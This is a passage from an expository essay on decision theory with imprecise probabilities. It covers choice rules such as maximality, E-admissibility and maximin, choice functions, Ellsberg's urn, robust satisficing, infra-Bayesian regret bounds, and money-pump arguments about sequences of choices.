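No probability function fits these prices either. A price of 0.6 for Y requires tickets 1–89 to have a probability of 0.4. Given that probability, the price of X implies an expected value of 0.56 for Z, but the agent's price for Z is 0.76. For each gamble, one can still list the probability functions under which it is worth at least its buying price. In the linear theory, the functions that appear on every list form the credal set. Here no function is on every list. Closure under addition would guarantee that one is, but Miranda and Zaffalon do not think their theory needs this. They say that the theory describes an agent's behaviour rather than its inner world, and that in general one cannot derive probabilities or utilities from it. This is a considerable loss for anyone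 who wanted desirability as a foundation for probabilities and utilities.

### Separating acceptable gambles from the rest

Miranda and Zaffalon leave open how an agent could find out which operator describes its attitudes. They consider classification, the machine-learning task of sorting examples into two classes, a promising approach. In *Nonlinear Desirability as a Linear Classification Problem*, Casanova, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2021) consider an agent that has accepted finitely many gambles and rejected finitely many others. They show, for several sets of axioms, that checking whether the agent respects the axioms amounts to looking for a certain kind of classifier that separates the accepted gambles from the rejected ones.

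For complete judgements that satisfy D1 to D4, the classifier is linear. With two states it is a straight line through the origin, with weights proportional to the agent's probabilities. Weaker axioms allow the boundary to curve. If x is the saver's payoff on heads and y her payoff on tails, her boundary is the curve (10,000 + x)(10,000 + y) = 100,000,000. The bets she accepts form a convex set, so she also accepts any average of two of them. Casanova Flores includes convexity among the weaker conditions in her thesis. A feature mapping, which gives each gamble new coordinates, can make a curved boundary straight. For the saver, replacing each payoff with the resulting change in the logarithm of her wealth is enough, but other cases need extra dimensions.

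Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023) connect the two approaches in *Closure operators, classifiers and desirability*. They require the classifier to be monotone, meaning that raising a payoff never makes an acceptable gamble unacceptable. In the linear theory, the separating hyperplane theorem links desirable gambles to probabilities, and monotonicity lets them extend this theorem to nonlinear classifiers.

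Classification also shows why weaker axioms yield fewer conclusions. Many classifiers usually fit a finite list of judgements, and a further gamble follows from the list only if all of them accept it. Weaker axioms allow a larger family of classifiers, so more of them fit the list and fewer gambles follow. If any monotone boundary is allowed, an agent that has accepted some gambles is committed only to those, to gambles that pay at least as much, and to positive gambles. The agent would have to judge many more gambles to get as much guidance as the linear theory provides.

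### Desirable things

*A theory of desirable things* (De Bock, 2023) replaces gambles with things of any kind. For example, the things can be pizzas, and the desirable ones those that De Bock's friend Arthur likes. A person judges some things desirable and others not, and an abstract closure operator determines what else must be desirable. A set of things counts as desirable if it contains at least one desirable thing. Suppose we remember that Arthur likes either the margherita or the marinara, but not which, and our closure operator encodes the rule that if he likes a pizza, he also likes it with olives. Then he likes at least one of the two with olives.

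In *Desirable sets of things and their logic*, De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock (2023) identify the logic behind such judgements and use it to represent complicated models in terms of simpler ones. Their results cover both desirable gambles and choice functions, which return the options an agent does not reject. But at this level of generality, coherence means only that someone has followed the chosen operator. The logic does not determine whether that operator is reasonable, for pizzas or for money.

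### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak gives up much less of the standard theory. Her agent has exact probabilities and utilities, and a function r that measures its attitude to risk. To value a lottery, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better one. The result is expected utility if r(p) = p, while an agent with r(p) = p² gives less weight to uncertain gains.

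Suppose r(p) = p², and nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. W is worth 1, and X is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. Y is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and Z is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore prefers W to X and Z to Y, as in Allais's example, with the same prizes and chances that Allais used. Miranda and Zaffalon point out that their pricing formula can be written in Buchak's form. One way is to treat the three groups of tickets as equally likely, with r(1/3) = 0.4 and r(2/3) = 0.6.

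Buchak's theory therefore gives definite advice where nonlinear desirability only permits a pattern of choice, because it assigns a single number to every lottery and so makes the agent's preferences complete. Someone who cannot say how likely rain is, or how much five million is worth to her, has the same difficulty applying Buchak's theory as applying expected utility.

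## Choosing when no option is best

An agent with incomplete preferences still has to act. If the walker's judgements do not settle whether to take the umbrella, she will leave the house with it or without it anyway. Her set of desirable gambles determines her preferences between options, but she also needs a rule for choosing from a menu where no option beats all the others.

### Four rules and one coin

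Suppose somebody is about to toss a coin that the agent has never seen, and the agent's credal set contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1. The agent may take a ticket that pays 1 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails, a sure payment of 0.4, or the heads ticket for a fee of 0.1. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, including these four:

- Interval dominance rejects an option if its upper prevision is below the lower prevision of some other option.
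- Maximality rejects an option if the agent strictly prefers one other option to it. In terms of the credal set, that other option has a higher expected value under every probability function.
- E-admissibility keeps an option if at least one probability function in the credal set gives it an expected value as high as that of any other option.
- Maximin keeps only the options with the highest lower prevision.

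| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | keeps | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| Tails ticket | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | keeps | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| Sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | keeps | keeps | rejects | keeps |
| Heads ticket for a fee | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.9 | keeps | rejects | rejects | rejects |

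Interval dominance is too permissive. It keeps the heads ticket with the fee, even though that ticket is worse than the free heads ticket by 0.1 however the coin lands. This happens because the rule calculates each ticket's range of expected value separately and compares only the ranges, as if the tickets depended on different coins. It is still useful for screening a long list of options, since it needs only the lowest and highest expected value of each.

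The other three rules disagree about the sure payment. If p is the probability of heads, the better ticket is worth the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 0.5. The sure payment is never best, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it because neither ticket beats it under every probability. The heads ticket is worth less than 0.4 when p is below 0.4, and the tails ticket is worth less than 0.4 when p is above 0.6. Maximin selects the sure payment because each ticket might be worth nothing.

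De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, notes that every E-admissible option is also maximal. If an option is best under one of the probabilities, no rival can be better than it under all of them. A maximin option is also maximal, because a rival with a higher expected value under every probability would have a higher lower prevision. But a maximin option need not be E-admissible, as the sure payment shows.

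The credal-set versions of maximality and E-admissibility let an agent refuse the heads ticket even when it is free, because heads may have probability zero. Axiom D1 rules this out. Authors who work with credal sets usually discard dominated options, such as this refusal, in a separate step.

The case for the sure payment weakens if the agent can toss a second coin, known to be fair, to decide which ticket to take. The agent then wins 1 with probability 1/2 however the unseen coin lands, so this mixture is worth 0.5 in both states and beats the sure payment. Once the mixture is on the menu, maximality rules out the sure payment and maximin selects the mixture. In general, maximality and E-admissibility agree if the menu contains every mixture of its options and the credal set is closed and convex. By the separating hyperplane theorem, if no mixture beats an option under every probability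 in the credal set, some probability in the set makes that option best.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, includes all mixtures in every menu, because an agent can almost always randomise, even if only in its head. This seems right when the state is already fixed. But if an opponent chooses the coin after seeing which ticket the agent holds, the mixture guarantees nothing. The agent must also stick with the result of its toss. A maximin agent that ends up with the heads ticket would rather have the sure payment, which is a problem about sequences of choices.

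### What comparisons of pairs leave out

Now suppose the sure payment rises to 0.6, the ticket with the fee is no longer available, and the agent is told that the coin has either two heads or two tails. One might represent the agent's beliefs by a set of two probability functions, one giving heads a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, or by the convex hull of that set, which adds every probability in between.

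The agent has the same strict preferences and the same desirable gambles with either set. This is because the expected value of the difference between two options is linear in p, so if it is positive at p = 0 and p = 1, it is positive everywhere in between. E-admissibility also permits either option from each pair, whichever set we use.

E-admissibility gives different results for the two-member set and its convex hull when all three options are available. With the two-member set, the heads ticket is best if p is 1 and the tails ticket is best if p is 0, so E-admissibility rejects the sure payment. The convex hull also includes p = 0.5, where each ticket is worth 0.5 and the sure payment is best, so E-admissibility keeps it. Since the pairwise preferences are the same in both cases, they cannot determine what the agent should reject from the full menu.

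The members of a credal set are opinions the agent might act on, and they need not match physical chances. So the fact that the coin cannot be fair does not make the two-member set the correct one. Someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails knows that it is not fair, but still values each ticket at 0.5 and sensibly takes the 0.6. Similarly, it will either rain tomorrow or not, but that does not make 0 and 1 the only reasonable probabilities of rain.

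The same reply applies to a case in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013). A manufacturer has biased a die so that either 1 has a probability of 1/4 and 2 has a probability of 1/12, or the reverse. The paper argues that replacing the two possible biases with their convex hull can cause needless indecision. For instance, the hull permits someone to choose a sure payment of 0.2 over a ticket on either number, although one of the tickets is worth 0.25 under each bias. But a person who cannot tell which number the die favours may reasonably value each ticket at 1/6 and prefer the sure payment.

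Teddy Seidenfeld has a better argument for sets that are not convex. De Bock and De Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, illustrate it with a patient in Brussels and the weather at the South Pole. If the weather has no bearing on the patient's illness, it is unreasonable to pay to learn about the weather in order to choose her treatment.

Suppose one treatment cures the patient only if she has an infection, and the other only if she does not. Under one opinion, an infection and a polar storm each have a probability of 0.9. Under another, each has a probability of 0.1. The two events are independent under both opinions. A doctor who uses the first treatment if there is a storm and the second otherwise will cure the patient with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 under either opinion. But under each opinion, using one of the treatments regardless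 of the weather cures her with probability 0.9, so E-admissibility rejects the doctor's plan even if the weather report is free.

Taking the convex hull of the two opinions changes the answer, because the hull includes their average. Storms and infections are correlated under that average, so the polar plan still cures the patient with probability 0.82, while each treatment on its own does so with probability 0.5. E-admissibility then permits the doctor to pay up to 0.32 of the value of a cure to get the weather report. Maximality does worse, permitting a price of up to 0.72 even with only the two original opinions, because neither treatment beats the plan under both opinions.

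De Bock and De Cooman show that Seidenfeld's requirement has very strong consequences and suggest that one could use it to argue for E-admissibility. The argument applies only if the doctor considers the weather irrelevant. If the two opinions were rival hypotheses about a common cause, a storm would be evidence of infection, and paying for the report could make sense.

### Judging that at least one gamble is desirable

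A choice function C takes a menu A, a finite set of options, and returns the subset C(A) of options that the agent does not reject. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) extends a finite list of such choices to new menus. It stresses that when C(A) contains several options, the agent lacks the information to choose between them and has not "chosen" them all.

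De Bock and De Cooman (2018), in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, connect choice functions to desirable gambles. On their reading, an agent rejects an option u from a menu if the menu contains some v that the agent strictly prefers to u, so that v − u is desirable. The agent need not specify which v this is. In the example of the two-headed or two-tailed coin, subtracting the sure payment of 0.6 from each ticket gives (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4). To reject the sure payment, the agent must judge that at least one of these gambles is desirable. They cannot both be desirable, because their sum, (−0.2, −0.2), is a sure loss.

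Let K be the collection of all finite sets of gambles that, in the agent's judgement, contain at least one desirable gamble. De Bock and De Cooman call K coherent if it satisfies five axioms:

- K does not contain the empty set.
- If K contains a set, it also contains that set without the zero gamble.
- K contains {f} for every positive gamble f.
- Suppose K contains A and B. For every f in A and g in B, choose a combination λf + μg whose coefficients are not negative and not both zero. Then K contains the set of all these combinations.
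- If K contains a set, it contains every larger finite set.

The fourth axiom extends additivity and scaling to sets of gambles. If some f in A and some g in B are desirable, their combination is desirable too. The agent may not know which f and g these are, but the set of all the combinations must contain a desirable one. For example, suppose an agent judges at least one of (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4) desirable. Adding the positive gamble (0.2, 0) to the first and (0, 0.2) to the second shows that at least one of (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) is desirable. These are the two sides of an even-money bet on heads, so the agent must want at least one side, though it need not say which.

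The fifth axiom implies that an option rejected from a menu stays rejected when the menu grows. Economists call this Sen's condition α. Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all satisfy it.

The main theorem states that K is coherent exactly when some non-empty collection of coherent sets of desirable gambles represents it. K then contains a set of gambles if every set in the collection contains at least one of those gambles. Each set in the collection is a member of the committee, so the agent rejects an option when every member prefers another option to it, even if they prefer different ones. This generalises E-admissibility to committees whose members may themselves have incomplete preferences. Maximality is the case where the committee has one member.

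Stronger axioms restrict who can be on the committee. One important axiom is the mixing property. If the agent rejects one of a menu's original options after mixtures of those options are added, the agent must also reject it from the original menu. Maximality violates this property, because an agent using it rejects the sure payment of 0.4 only after we add the mixture of the two tickets. The results below combine those of *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* with De Bock's.

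| Condition added to coherence | What represents the choices |
|---|---|
| For every non-zero f, at least one of f and −f is desirable | complete sets of desirable gambles |
| Mixing | lexicographic probabilities, if there are finitely many states |
| Archimedean condition | lower previsions |
| Archimedean condition and mixing | probability functions, with choice by E-admissibility |
| Archimedean condition, and every rejection is due to one particular better option | probability functions, with choice by maximality |

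Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane axiomatised choice functions for horse lotteries in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2010). They showed that any two different sets of probability functions, whatever their shape, differ in some of the choices they allow under E-admissibility. The coin with two heads or two tails is a simple example. De Bock and De Cooman credit Seidenfeld with persuading them to look beyond pairwise preferences. Their representation by mixing choice functions resembles the 2010 result but does not require its Archimedean axiom.

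*Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* (De Cooman, 2020) extends the theory to more general options and characterises both E-admissibility and maximality for them. The extension does not need Zaffalon and Miranda's worst outcome, because it works directly with the differences between lotteries and treats all prizes alike.

An agent can judge that at least one of two gambles is desirable without committing itself to accept either one. The judgement still seems to have content, because it commits the agent to refusing the sure payment while both tickets are on offer, and one can check whether the agent keeps to that.

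### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn, in which only the share of red marbles is known, is a test of how much these rules explain. People usually bet on red rather than blue, and on "not red" rather than "not blue".

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Not red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Not blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

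If these choices express strict preferences, the agent finds both "red minus blue", which is the gamble (1, −1, 0), and "not red minus not blue", which is (−1, 1, 0), desirable. Each gamble is the negative of the other, so no coherent set of desirable gambles contains both.

The conflict disappears if the choices are merely permissible. Blue may be more or less likely than red, so maximality and E-admissibility allow both options in each pair. An agent that cannot rank the bets may take red from one pair and "not red" from the other without contradicting itself. If both bets are played, it is certain to win exactly 1.

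This reading makes the choices permissible but doesn't explain the pattern. The same rules allow taking blue and "not blue", which few people do. If we also added a penny to the prize for blue, someone who was merely picking might switch, but someone who kept insisting on red would seem to have a preference after all.

Maximin does predict the pattern, because red and "not red" each have the higher lower prevision in their pair, but it violates independence. Adding a yellow ticket to the bet on red gives "not blue", and adding the same ticket to the bet on blue gives "not red". This reverses the agent's preference, because the yellow ticket wins in cases where the bet on blue loses.

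Levi's approach is a compromise. The agent first finds the E-admissible options and may then use caution to choose among them. This predicts Ellsberg's pattern and still excludes options that are not best under any of the agent's probabilities. But it violates Sen's condition α. Offered only the heads ticket and the sure payment of 0.4, a cautious agent takes the payment. If we add the tails ticket, the payment is no longer E-admissible, so the agent must take one of the tickets. It may take the heads ticket, which it rejected when the tails ticket wasn't available.

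### Robust choice or aversion to ambiguity

Economists call uncertainty without exact probabilities ambiguity, and a dislike of it ambiguity aversion. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised maximin over a set of probabilities, which became a standard model of ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that such models do not show Ellsberg's choices to be rational. Nehring agrees but defends ambiguity itself as a state of belief. He keeps independence, gives up completeness, and argues that a rational agent should aim for a robust choice, one that takes due account of every opinion in the credal set but need not be best under all of them.

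The main example is Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if there is none. Suppose there are 40 faiths and no evidence about any of them. E-admissibility permits each faith, because some probability function assigns probability 1 to its god's existence.

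Nehring objects that any reason for choosing one faith is an equally good reason for choosing another, so the agent can only pick at random. A random faith has an expected value of 9/40 − 11 × 39/40 = −10.5 if a god exists, and −1 if none does. Both are worse than a secular life, so he concludes that a secular life is the only rational choice. If he is right, E-admissibility is too permissive. Its defenders can reply that choosing one faith, even arbitrarily, is a different option from a lottery over all of them. Unlike the lottery, no single faith is worse than a secular life under every probability.

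Nehring's principles also make choices depend on the menu. In another of his examples, the agent has no opinion about which of three states is actual. It can decline to bet or take (3, −2, −2). If the menu also includes (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3), the situation resembles the wager. Choosing among the three bets at random has an expected loss of 1/3 in every state, so the agent declines.

If (5, −5, −5) replaces the two extra bets, no option distinguishes the second state from the third, so Nehring merges them. Compared with (3, −2), declining gives (−3, 2) and the larger bet gives (2, −3). These are the same payoffs with the states swapped, and an equal mixture of them loses 0.5 in either state. The agent therefore takes (3, −2, −2), which it would refuse from the other menu.

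Nehring accepts this. He distinguishes the judgement that an act is good, which should not depend on the alternatives, from the judgement that choosing it from a given menu has the best support. The distinction is coherent, but it has the awkward consequence that anyone can get the agent to take (3, −2, −2) by also offering (5, −5, −5), which the agent will not take.

Nehring also tentatively proposes a specific rule. For each extreme point of the credal set, it rescales expected values so that the best admissible option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Between two options that the agent cannot rank, this amounts to tossing a fair coin, whatever the stakes. For example, an agent with no opinion about an event would toss a coin to decide whether to accept a bet that wins 100 if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise. Nehring replies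 that anyone who would accept such a bet because of the stakes already has an opinion, in this case that the event's probability is above 1/101, and should reflect that opinion in their credal set.

Maximin, by contrast, is too cautious in many cases. An agent who follows it prefers a sure 0.01 to the heads ticket for the unseen coin. Nehring objects that the agent responds to a single one-sided opinion and ignores the others. He does not call the agent paranoid, since the agent need not believe that the worst probability is correct.

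He sketches a scale between incomplete preferences and maximin. For a number γ from 0 to 1, the agent finds f at least as good as g if

γ [L(f) − L(g)] + (1 − γ) L(f − g) ≥ 0.

When γ is 0, f must be at least as good as g under every probability, and when γ is 1, the agent follows maximin. For red against blue, L(f) − L(g) is 1/3 and L(f − g) is −1/3, so the left-hand side is (2γ − 1)/3. The same figures apply to "not red" against "not blue". When γ is above 1/2, the agent therefore strictly prefers red to blue and "not red" to "not blue", which is Ellsberg's pattern. It can have these preferences while remaining undecided about many other choices.

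### Good enough under most probabilities

Policy analysts have a different remedy for rules under which one probability function determines the choice. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, they simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing, the norm behind this practice. Applied to a credal set, this norm recommends the option whose expected value is satisfactory under the largest share of the probability functions.

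Mogensen and Thorstad object to E-admissibility because it permits a policy that only one member of the committee supports, even if the policy would be disastrous according to the rest. They expect that it would permit all three options in a RAND study that compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 plausible futures. Maximality permits every policy that E-admissibility permits, and sometimes more. Maximin gives all the influence to the most pessimistic members.

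Counting how often each option is satisfactory, rather than how often it is best, avoids splitting the vote between similar options. Suppose combining a tax with subsidies is best under 60 per cent of the probability functions, and a tax alone is best under the other 40 per cent. If the menu contains two versions of the combination, each best under 30 per cent, the tax alone wins when we count how often each option is best. But both versions can be satisfactory under the same probability function, so they need not divide the 60 per cent between them when we count satisfactory options. This works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

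But the threshold must not depend on which options are available. RAND's analysts usually define a satisfactory policy as one that does nearly as well as the best available, so adding an option can make an existing one unsatisfactory and change which of the existing options is chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold, which satisfies Sen's condition α. They add that a fixed threshold suits decisions about avoiding catastrophes, since a catastrophe is no less bad when it is unavoidable.

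A fixed threshold also has problems, as the unseen coin shows. Suppose we measure shares of the probabilities by interval length. If the threshold for a satisfactory option is 0.4, the sure payment of 0.4 meets it at every probability, while each ticket meets it at only 60 per cent of them. If the threshold is 0.45, the sure payment never meets it, while each ticket meets it at 55 per cent. A small change in the threshold therefore reverses the recommendation, and the agent's beliefs do not determine where the threshold should be.

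A deeper difficulty is that measuring shares requires weights on the members of the credal set, and these weights look like probabilities of probabilities. If they are, the agent can use them to average the members. For the unseen coin, this gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the kind of exact opinion the agent declined to form. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights need not be probabilities, because the members of the set need not be rival hypotheses of which exactly one is correct. They admit that policy analysts often talk as if there were one correct probability that nobody knows. Even if the reply succeeds, the agent still needs a reason to use one set of weights rather than another.

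### Worst-case guarantees for learning agents

Maximin at least offers a guarantee, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have used it as the basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents. A standard Bayesian learner has good guarantees if one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly, which is unlikely when the environment is far more complicated than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability functions, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the others open. For example, it can fix every second digit in a sequence at 0 and allow anything for the rest. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

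Regret measures how well such an agent learns. It is the amount by which the learner falls short of the total it could guarantee if it knew from the start which hypothesis is true. Suppose one machine pays 1 with a probability of at least 0.5 in every round, another does so with a probability of at least 0.3, and the learner does not know which is which. An informed agent can guarantee an average of 0.5 per round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds, so a learner that expects to win 460 has a regret of 40. If the worse machine pays as often as the better one, the learner may never tell them apart, but it then has no regret.

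In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on regret for a broad class of such problems. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of probability functions to every decision, and an adversary that sees the history may choose any member of the set in each round. Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some fixed power below 1. If regret equalled the number of rounds to the power 3/4, the average regret per round would be about 0.03 after a million rounds and would keep falling. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation the agent would need.

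These results make maximin more attractive for learning, because the agent can become less cautious as it finds out which hypothesis holds. How much less cautious depends on its hypotheses. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between the heads ticket and a sure 0.4, and its only hypothesis is that anything can happen. If it takes the sure payment 1,000 times and the coin lands heads every time, it collects 400 instead of 1,000. Its regret is still zero, because 400 is all its hypothesis guarantees. If we add the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, the guarantee under that hypothesis is 1,000, and an agent with low regret must learn to take the ticket.

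## Sequences of choices and sure loss

An agent that follows one of these rules can make a sequence of choices that are each permissible but together leave it worse off in every state than it needed to be. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that rational agents must have exact probabilities and complete preferences.

### Two bets on rain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers an agent that cares only about money, which it values linearly, and gives rain a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. A bookmaker offers it bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent knows from the start that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion about rain will not change in between.

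| | Rain | Dry | Expected value if rain has probability p | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with an exact probability p for rain wants bet A if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, so it takes at least one of them. It need not take both, since an agent nearly certain of rain expects to gain more from bet B alone. But refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains. Elga notes that one can construct such a pair of bets for any agent with an inexact probability.

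The imprecise agent's set of desirable gambles contains (5, 5), by D1, but it contains neither bet, because each has a negative expected value under some of the agent's probabilities. If the agent could choose directly among the four rows of the table, maximality and E-admissibility would both reject "neither" and keep the other three. But the bookmaker offers the bets one at a time. The agent may refuse bet A, and when it then chooses between bet B and nothing, it may refuse again.

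Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. According to Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, Elga's argument has two premises. The first is a principle of sequential choice, which here requires a rational agent to accept at least one of the bets. The second is that no promising theory of imprecise belief can satisfy this principle.

### Is it irrational to refuse both?

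Isaac Levi's rule permits the double refusal, and he accepted this. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two separate decisions, and thought such an obligation would make judgement too rigid over time. Elga admits he has no further argument on this point. He asks readers to imagine an agent that knows everything in advance and still turns down the $5.

Refusing both bets is hard to defend as a plan, because the agent could see from the start that accepting both was better. It is easier to defend as the result of two separate choices, neither of which was a mistake when the agent made it.

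In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) argues that we can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. One way to develop this is to ask what holds under every probability in the set. Refusing bet A is a mistake if p is below 0.6, and refusing bet B is a mistake if p is above 0.4. So an agent that refuses both has definitely made a mistake, although neither refusal is definitely a mistake. A choice function can express this as the judgement that at least one of the two bets is desirable. This explains what is wrong with refusing both bets, but not what the agent should do when the bookmaker offers bet B.

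### Rules that exclude the double refusal

Elga also examines rules that would make the agent accept at least one bet. Under the midpoint rule, an agent bets as if its probability were the middle of its interval, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is then worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that if the evidence does not support an exact probability, it can hardly support an exact price.

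Sarah Moss found a further defect in the midpoint rule, which Elga later acknowledged. An agent that follows the rule may bet in a way that no rational agent with exact probabilities would. For example, the agent that judged only that state b is at least as likely as state c has intervals for a, b and c with midpoints 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. It would therefore pay up to 1.25 for three tickets, one on each state, that together return 1.

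A second proposal is that acting changes what the agent believes. On this proposal, an agent that refuses bet A narrows its probability of rain to between 0.6 and 0.8, and then accepts bet B. Elga replies that wearing a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket is no evidence of rain, so it should not make anyone more confident of rain.

The remaining two proposals do not change the agent's beliefs. On the first, an agent that refuses bet A also plans to accept bet B, and carries out the plan. On the second, each refusal is rational on its own, but refusing both bets is not. Elga objects to both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She might be considering bet B after refusing bet A, or without ever having been offered bet A. The consequences of taking bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to take it in the first but not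 in the second. He also sees no reason for her to keep a plan if she doesn't mind breaking plans.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions.

The agent can also take bet B into account when it decides about bet A. Maximin, which Sahlin and Weirich defend against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, then does well. An agent that holds bet A will add bet B, since together they guarantee 5 and bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −5. An agent that has refused bet A will refuse bet B as well, because its lowest expected value is −7.5. The first decision is therefore effectively between 5 and 0, so the agent accepts bet A and then bet B. Sally's case is no objection to this, because the agent takes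 bet A for its future consequences, which really are different when bet B will follow.

This reply requires the agent to use maximin, which is extremely cautious. An agent that uses maximality can't predict its choices as well, because it may take or refuse bet B whether or not it took bet A.

### Trading down through an incomparable option

The agent in Elga's example only misses a gain, but an agent with incomplete preferences can also lose money it already had. Take again the agent that can compare neither $40 nor $41 with a ticket that pays $100 if an unseen coin lands heads. If it starts with $41, it can swap that for the ticket and then swap the ticket for $40, which leaves it $1 poorer.

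The first swap changes the agent's payoffs by +59 on heads and −41 on tails, and the second by −60 on heads and +40 on tails. Together they lose 1 either way, so no coherent set of desirable gambles could contain both. If the agent's probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, its set contains neither. The theory therefore never commits an agent to trades that add up to a sure loss, but it also doesn't forbid an undecided agent from making them.

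Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits every step but also permits refusing at some point. Cyclic preferences lead to forcing pumps, even for agents that look ahead. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a version that does not assume the agent would stay rational after an irrational choice. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It holds X, and may pay a dollar to keep X and end the trading. If it declines, it may take Y and stop, and if it declines that too, it chooses between Z and X. It would choose Z at the last step, so it would take Y at the second. It prefers X minus a dollar to Y, so it pays the dollar at the first step, although it could have kept X for free by declining both offers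 and choosing X at the end. A coherent set excludes such preferences, because the differences X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X add up to zero.

The pump with the ticket is non-forcing, so it is a poor way to make money. The agent may keep the ticket, in which case the exploiter has only sold it for $41. Whether the agent can end up with $40 depends on how it approaches a sequence of choices.

| Approach | What the agent does | Can it end up with $40? |
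|---|---|---|
| Myopic | treats each choice as if it were the only one | yes |
| Naive | follows a plan that looks acceptable now, without asking whether it will stick to it | yes, if it plans to keep the ticket and then reconsiders |
| Sophisticated | predicts its later choices and works backwards from them | depends on how it treats choices it cannot predict |
| Resolute | adopts an acceptable plan and carries it out | no |

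Resolute choice is the simplest way to avoid the sure loss, but in other problems a resolute agent has to follow its plan even when it prefers another available option. A sophisticated agent never has to do that, but it must work backwards from a prediction of its later choice, and its preferences do not determine whether it would keep the ticket or take the $40.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson proposes a precautionary rule for such cases. Choosing X over Y is irrational if something X may lead to is worse than something Y may lead to, and nothing Y may lead to is worse than anything X may lead to. The agent should therefore keep its $41, because the first swap may lead to $40 and cannot lead to anything better than $41.

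For Elga's bets, the rule requires the agent to accept bet A. Refusing it may leave the agent with nothing, which is worse than holding both bets. Accepting it leaves the agent with either bet A alone or both bets, and neither is worse than anything the agent might get after refusing. So an agent that uses maximality and takes this precaution never refuses both bets. Elga's list of possible rules does not include this rule.

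But the same caution makes the agent vulnerable to another money pump. The agent again starts with $41, which it keeps if it declines every offer.

| Stage | The agent may take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40, and stop | go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | $39, and stop | go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | the ticket, and stop | go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | the ticket less a $1 fee | keep the $41 |

At stage 4 the agent may choose either option. At stage 3 it should therefore take the ticket, because continuing may lead to the same ticket minus a fee, and the $41 is no better than the ticket. At stage 2 the choice is then between $39 and the ticket, and the agent may choose either. At stage 1, continuing may lead to $39, which is worse than $40, and the ticket is no better than $40. So the agent takes the $40, although it could have kept $41. The pump is forcing because every step follows from the precautionary rule.

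Gustafsson derives the precaution needed here from more basic principles, which we can follow in the simpler case of $41, the ticket and $40:

1. Swapping $41 for the ticket and then the ticket for $40 is an irrational sequence.
2. If a sequence is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in it is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational, because the agent does not prefer the ticket to $40, and the $41 is no longer available.
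4. So the first swap is irrational.
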